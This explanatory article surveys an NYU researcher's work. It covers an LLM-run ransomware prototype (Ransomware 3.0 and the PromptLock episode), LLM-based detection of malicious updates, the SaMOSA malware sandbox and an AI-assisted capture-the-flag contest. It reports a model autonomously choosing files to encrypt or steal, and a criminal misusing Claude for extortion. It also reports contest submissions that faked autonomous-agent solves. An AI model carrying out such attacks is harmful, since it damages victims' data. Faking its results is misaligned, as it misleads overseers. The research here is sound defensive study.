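Ransomware is malware that locks or steals files so that criminals can demand payment for them. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) asked whether an LLM could run such an attack by itself once the malware was on a machine. In their prototype, the model surveyed the computer, picked out valuable files, chose whether to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and wrote the ransom note. Md Raz, another doctoral student at NYU Tandon, led the project, and Udeshi is the second of the paper's six authors.

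The team tested models with downloadable weights on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, all in an isolated laboratory. According to NYU Tandon, the models correctly flagged 63–96% of the sensitive files, depending on the environment. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill, and the paper puts the cost at about $0.70 with GPT-5. That is about $30 per million tokens, three times OpenAI's launch price for GPT-5's output, so the real cost was probably lower. Raz and colleagues argue that gangs now concentrate on large organisations, where the average payment exceeds $2 million, but that cheap automation could make smaller victims worth attacking.

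NYU Tandon's announcement overstates what the system did by describing it as handling every step from breaking into a computer onwards. The experiment began after the break-in and did not include spreading to other machines, gaining extra privileges, evading security software or negotiating the payment.

In one closely recorded test on the company server, the model identified nine of ten sensitive files and encrypted all nine. It refused to extract personal information, but this only made the ransom note less personal. The recordings showed almost none of the heavy disk activity that usually reveals ransomware, which Raz and colleagues attribute to the model's choice of a few valuable files. However, encrypting nine files is a small job for any program, and the system calls they plotted did not capture file overwriting. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well such an attack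 would hide on a real server with thousands of documents.

### The PromptLock alarm

During final testing, the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a website where researchers check whether security software recognises a file as malicious. They did not clearly mark it as academic work (iTnews, *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*). The security company ESET (2025) found the files in late August, named them PromptLock and announced them as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

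NYU Tandon later said that ESET had believed criminals were developing PromptLock. ESET was more cautious in its own announcement, where it said that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. On 3 September, after the NYU team contacted it, ESET added a note about the academic study but stood by its description of the samples as the first known case.

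Raz said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* that ransomware was getting worse while AI was improving, and the team wanted to know whether the two could be combined. Nobody had yet seen such a combination in use. NYU Tandon presented the study as an early warning that would give defenders time to prepare. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it started a public discussion of defences.

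The team withheld scripts, requests to the model and records of the malware's behaviour because it feared that attackers could use them. It also wrote in the paper that it had released no usable samples. That is hard to reconcile with the upload to VirusTotal, where ESET obtained Windows and Linux versions. NYU Tandon maintains that the prototype does not work outside the laboratory, in which case the upload did little harm beyond the false alarm, which a clear label might have prevented.

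Published criticism was more about the threat than the ethics. Anton Cherepanov, a malware researcher at ESET, said in The Stack's *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet* that the current version "does not pose a serious threat". The model writes different code on every run, which makes that code hard to recognise, but security software could flag the program that requests it, because that program stays the same. Raz told CyberScoop that no major antivirus product had detected the upload. Both statements can be true, because antivirus companies often need to see a new program before they can recognise it.

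SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* emphasised that criminals were already using AI for extortion. In the month PromptLock was discovered, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations. Raz and colleagues advise defenders to monitor access to sensitive files, plant decoy files, and control which AI services their computers can contact. They also want AI developers to train models to detect abuse better. The decoys look especially promising because a model searching for the most valuable files should target a convincing fake.

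### Finding malicious code in an update

Udeshi's next project was purely defensive. Attackers sometimes hide malicious code in a software update, or in a library that many other programs use. Embedded devices are particularly exposed because they are hard to reach and update, so a corrupted version can stay on them for a long time. In *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (2025), Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues tried to catch such code by comparing the binary of each update with that of the previous version. Two of the seven authors were at the company Narf Industries, and the others were at NYU Tandon.

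A tool built on Ghidra matches the functions in the two binaries and discards the unchanged ones, so an LLM does not have to read the whole program. The LLM then summarises each new, deleted or modified function. It starts with functions that do not depend on others in the set, so it already has summaries of the called code when it reaches those that do. For modified functions, it also receives a list of the changed lines.

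Next, the model rates each function as none, low, medium or high in five categories:

- B, sensitive behaviour, such as opening a network connection
- R, use of sensitive resources, such as system files
- C, harm to confidentiality, such as leaking passwords
- I, harm to integrity, such as overwriting files
- A, harm to availability, such as disabling a service

The ratings for B and R become 0, 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6, and those for C, I and A become 0, 0.22, 0.39 or 0.56. The first two numbers give a combined value for sensitivity:

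S = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − R)

The other three give a combined value for possible harm in the same way:

M = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

The functional sensitivity score (FSS) is a weighted sum of the two:

FSS = 5.3S + 6.1M, rounded up to one decimal place.

Scores run from 0 to about 10. The formula imitates CVSS, the security industry's standard scale for vulnerability severity, and a single high rating is enough to raise the score considerably. For example, a function that sends a password file over the network might rate high on B, R and C and none on the rest. Then S is 0.84, M is 0.56 and the score is 7.9. But the score is 0 whenever M is 0, so if the model failed to detect the leak, this function would drop to the bottom of the list.

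In the last step, the model reads the summaries of the five or ten highest-scoring functions and decides whether the update is malicious. In some trials it also gets the changelog, the developers' list of what they changed.

To test the method, Udeshi and colleagues collected 104 versions of six open-source projects, including gzip, OpenSSL and SQLite. Pairing consecutive versions gave 98 updates. The team wrote three malware programs (ransomware, a remote-access tool and a botnet) and prepared four copies of each update, one clean and one with each type of malware. This gave 392 comparisons, 294 of them with malware.

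GPT-5 mini did best, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.64 when it had the top five functions and the changelog. This means 98% of its malware alerts were correct, but it missed 36% of the malicious updates, or about 106 of 294. Weighting the results for individual projects by the number of comparisons gives somewhat lower totals, with a precision of roughly 0.95 and a recall of 0.62. The hardest project was tar, a program for archiving files, where the model caught only 41% of the malware and about one alert in five was false. Tar and OpenSSL produced more false alarms than the other projects, probably because their legitimate code reads directories or encrypts data.

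The high precision also depends on three quarters of the test updates being malicious. The headline figures imply about four false alarms among the 98 clean updates, a rate of 4%. If one update in 1,000 contained malware, nearly every alert would be false, because the same tool would flag about 40 clean updates and have a 64% chance of catching the malicious one.

The scores were more dependable than the verdicts. With GPT-5 mini, the median score for malicious functions was three points higher than for benign ones. The same was true when the team tested the method on the 2024 XZ Utils attack, in which someone planted a backdoor in a compression library used throughout Linux. The clean and compromised versions differed in 79 functions, and both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ranked malicious functions among their top five. When each model used its own summaries, GPT-5 classified the update as malicious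 and GPT-5 mini classified it as benign. GPT-5 mini classified it correctly when given GPT-5's summaries.

The XZ result is encouraging because real attackers wrote and disguised that code, unlike the malware in the benchmark. But the attack was famous, and GPT-5's training data probably included accounts of it. For now, the method is better suited to helping an analyst choose which functions to read first than to approving updates automatically.

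### Malware that hides from its observers

Analysts can run a program they suspect is malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records its behaviour. Malware often does nothing suspicious there. Some samples check their surroundings and stay inactive if they find a bare or simulated system. Others wait for files or instructions from the criminals' server, which may since have moved or shut down.

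In *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) describe SaMOSA, a sandbox meant to overcome both problems. The team had already used it for the recorded test in *Ransomware 3.0*. SaMOSA emulates a computer running the full Ubuntu operating system instead of the stripped-down versions common in other Linux sandboxes. Analysts can add scripts that prepare the machine or imitate whatever the malware is waiting for. The emulator still leaves traces that malware could detect, so analysts may have to disguise them separately.

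SaMOSA records processor activity, disk access, network traffic and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) on a common timeline. It takes the first three measurements from outside the emulated computer, where the malware cannot tamper with them. Udeshi's earlier network-card study followed the same principle. SaMOSA can record system calls only from inside the emulated computer.

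The main trial consisted of three runs with Kinsing, malware that takes over computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the first, SaMOSA gave generic replies to Kinsing's network requests. Kinsing soon stopped, but its requests had already revealed which servers it was trying to reach. In the second, the team gave Kinsing real internet access for ten minutes, using a mobile connection to protect the university's network. Kinsing downloaded more components and began mining, which showed up as a surge in processor activity.

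For the third run, a tool extracted the servers' replies from the recorded traffic, and SaMOSA supplied them whenever Kinsing requested the same files. Because the malware was running rather than being played back from a recording, it could react to new conditions. The team could also supply its own files. One component had never downloaded because its server was unreachable, so the researchers substituted a harmless script to find out what would start it.

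Replaying the saved files delivered the mining program, but mining never began because it depended on a continuing exchange with a live server, which the files could not reproduce. Kinsing then tried other servers, followed by Tor, a network that conceals where traffic is going. The team counted 59 internet addresses that had not appeared in the live run, of which 50 belonged to Tor and only nine to possible control servers. Finding this fallback was useful because a defender who blocked only the addresses from the live run would have missed it.

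The replay tool handles only unencrypted web traffic, which is a serious restriction because malware can encrypt its connections. Udeshi and colleagues suggest intercepting encrypted traffic in a later version. They ran a second trial with CHAOS, a remote-access tool, and controlled the server themselves. Simultaneous spikes in disk and network activity led them to the moment when CHAOS created a new user account.

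### Students who compete with AI

Udeshi's group also continued to study CSAW's contest for teams that use AI, which grew from 33 participants in 2023 to 299 in 2025. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, March 2026) analysed the results. Udeshi is one of its six equal first authors, with Haoran Xi, Minghao Shao, Kimberly Milner, Venkata Sai Charan Putrevu and Nanda Rani.

The 2025 participants formed 95 teams in North America, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. A class for beginners had 29 participants, the standard contest had 265 and an expert contest had five. Teams in the standard contest had ten days to attempt 16 challenges and could choose how much to delegate for each one. Only 22 of the 75 registered teams made a valid submission:

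| Approach | How it worked | Teams | Mean solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | people directed a model through conversation | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | people built the agent but did not intervene | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | people and agents shared the work | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The gap may be slightly smaller than it looks, since the paper's counts for individual challenges give the human-in-the-loop teams an average of 3.2. More importantly, five teams are too few to support a general conclusion about agents. Xi and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that more experienced teams were probably more likely to build agents. Automation seemed to help most where a solver had to test many things quickly. In reverse engineering, neither autonomous team solved anything, but the hybrid teams achieved 44% of their possible solves, compared with 12% for the human-in-the-loop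 teams.

The organisers required complete logs of how each team found its flags and rejected six submissions in 2025. One common fault was a script that worked through the early steps of a solution and then printed a flag already written into its code. In another case, a participant gave a supposedly autonomous agent the main idea of the solution.

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify 48 conversation logs from the standard contest to see how much thinking people left to the models. In 29 (60%), the person mostly asked for answers and let the model lead, typically for about two rounds. Only seven were real collaborations, and these averaged ten rounds. Two human reviewers checked 15 of the classifications and agreed with 12, so the proportions are approximate.

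The researchers conclude that access to a model is not enough to make students participate actively. That seems right, but they did not measure what students learned, and plan to test them before and after future contests. In the 2025 scoring, creativity counted for half the marks and solved challenges for 30%, with a bonus for autonomous agents. In the beginners' class, 17 of 18 teams built a single agent that ran in a loop, and the other team separated planning from execution, as D-CIPHER does.

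### Position in late 2026

The journal version of the SaMOSA paper, dated 19 October 2026, lists Udeshi as a graduate student member of IEEE at NYU Tandon. He was then in the fifth year of his doctorate and does not appear to have announced a thesis defence or a new post by early December. NYU describes his doctoral work as designing ways to analyse running programs and monitor cyber-physical systems, which fits SaMOSA more closely than the CTF agents. The SaMOSA paper cites a forthcoming conference paper by Udeshi, Raz, Krishnamurthy, Karri and Khorrami on using a sandbox to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of a physical system.
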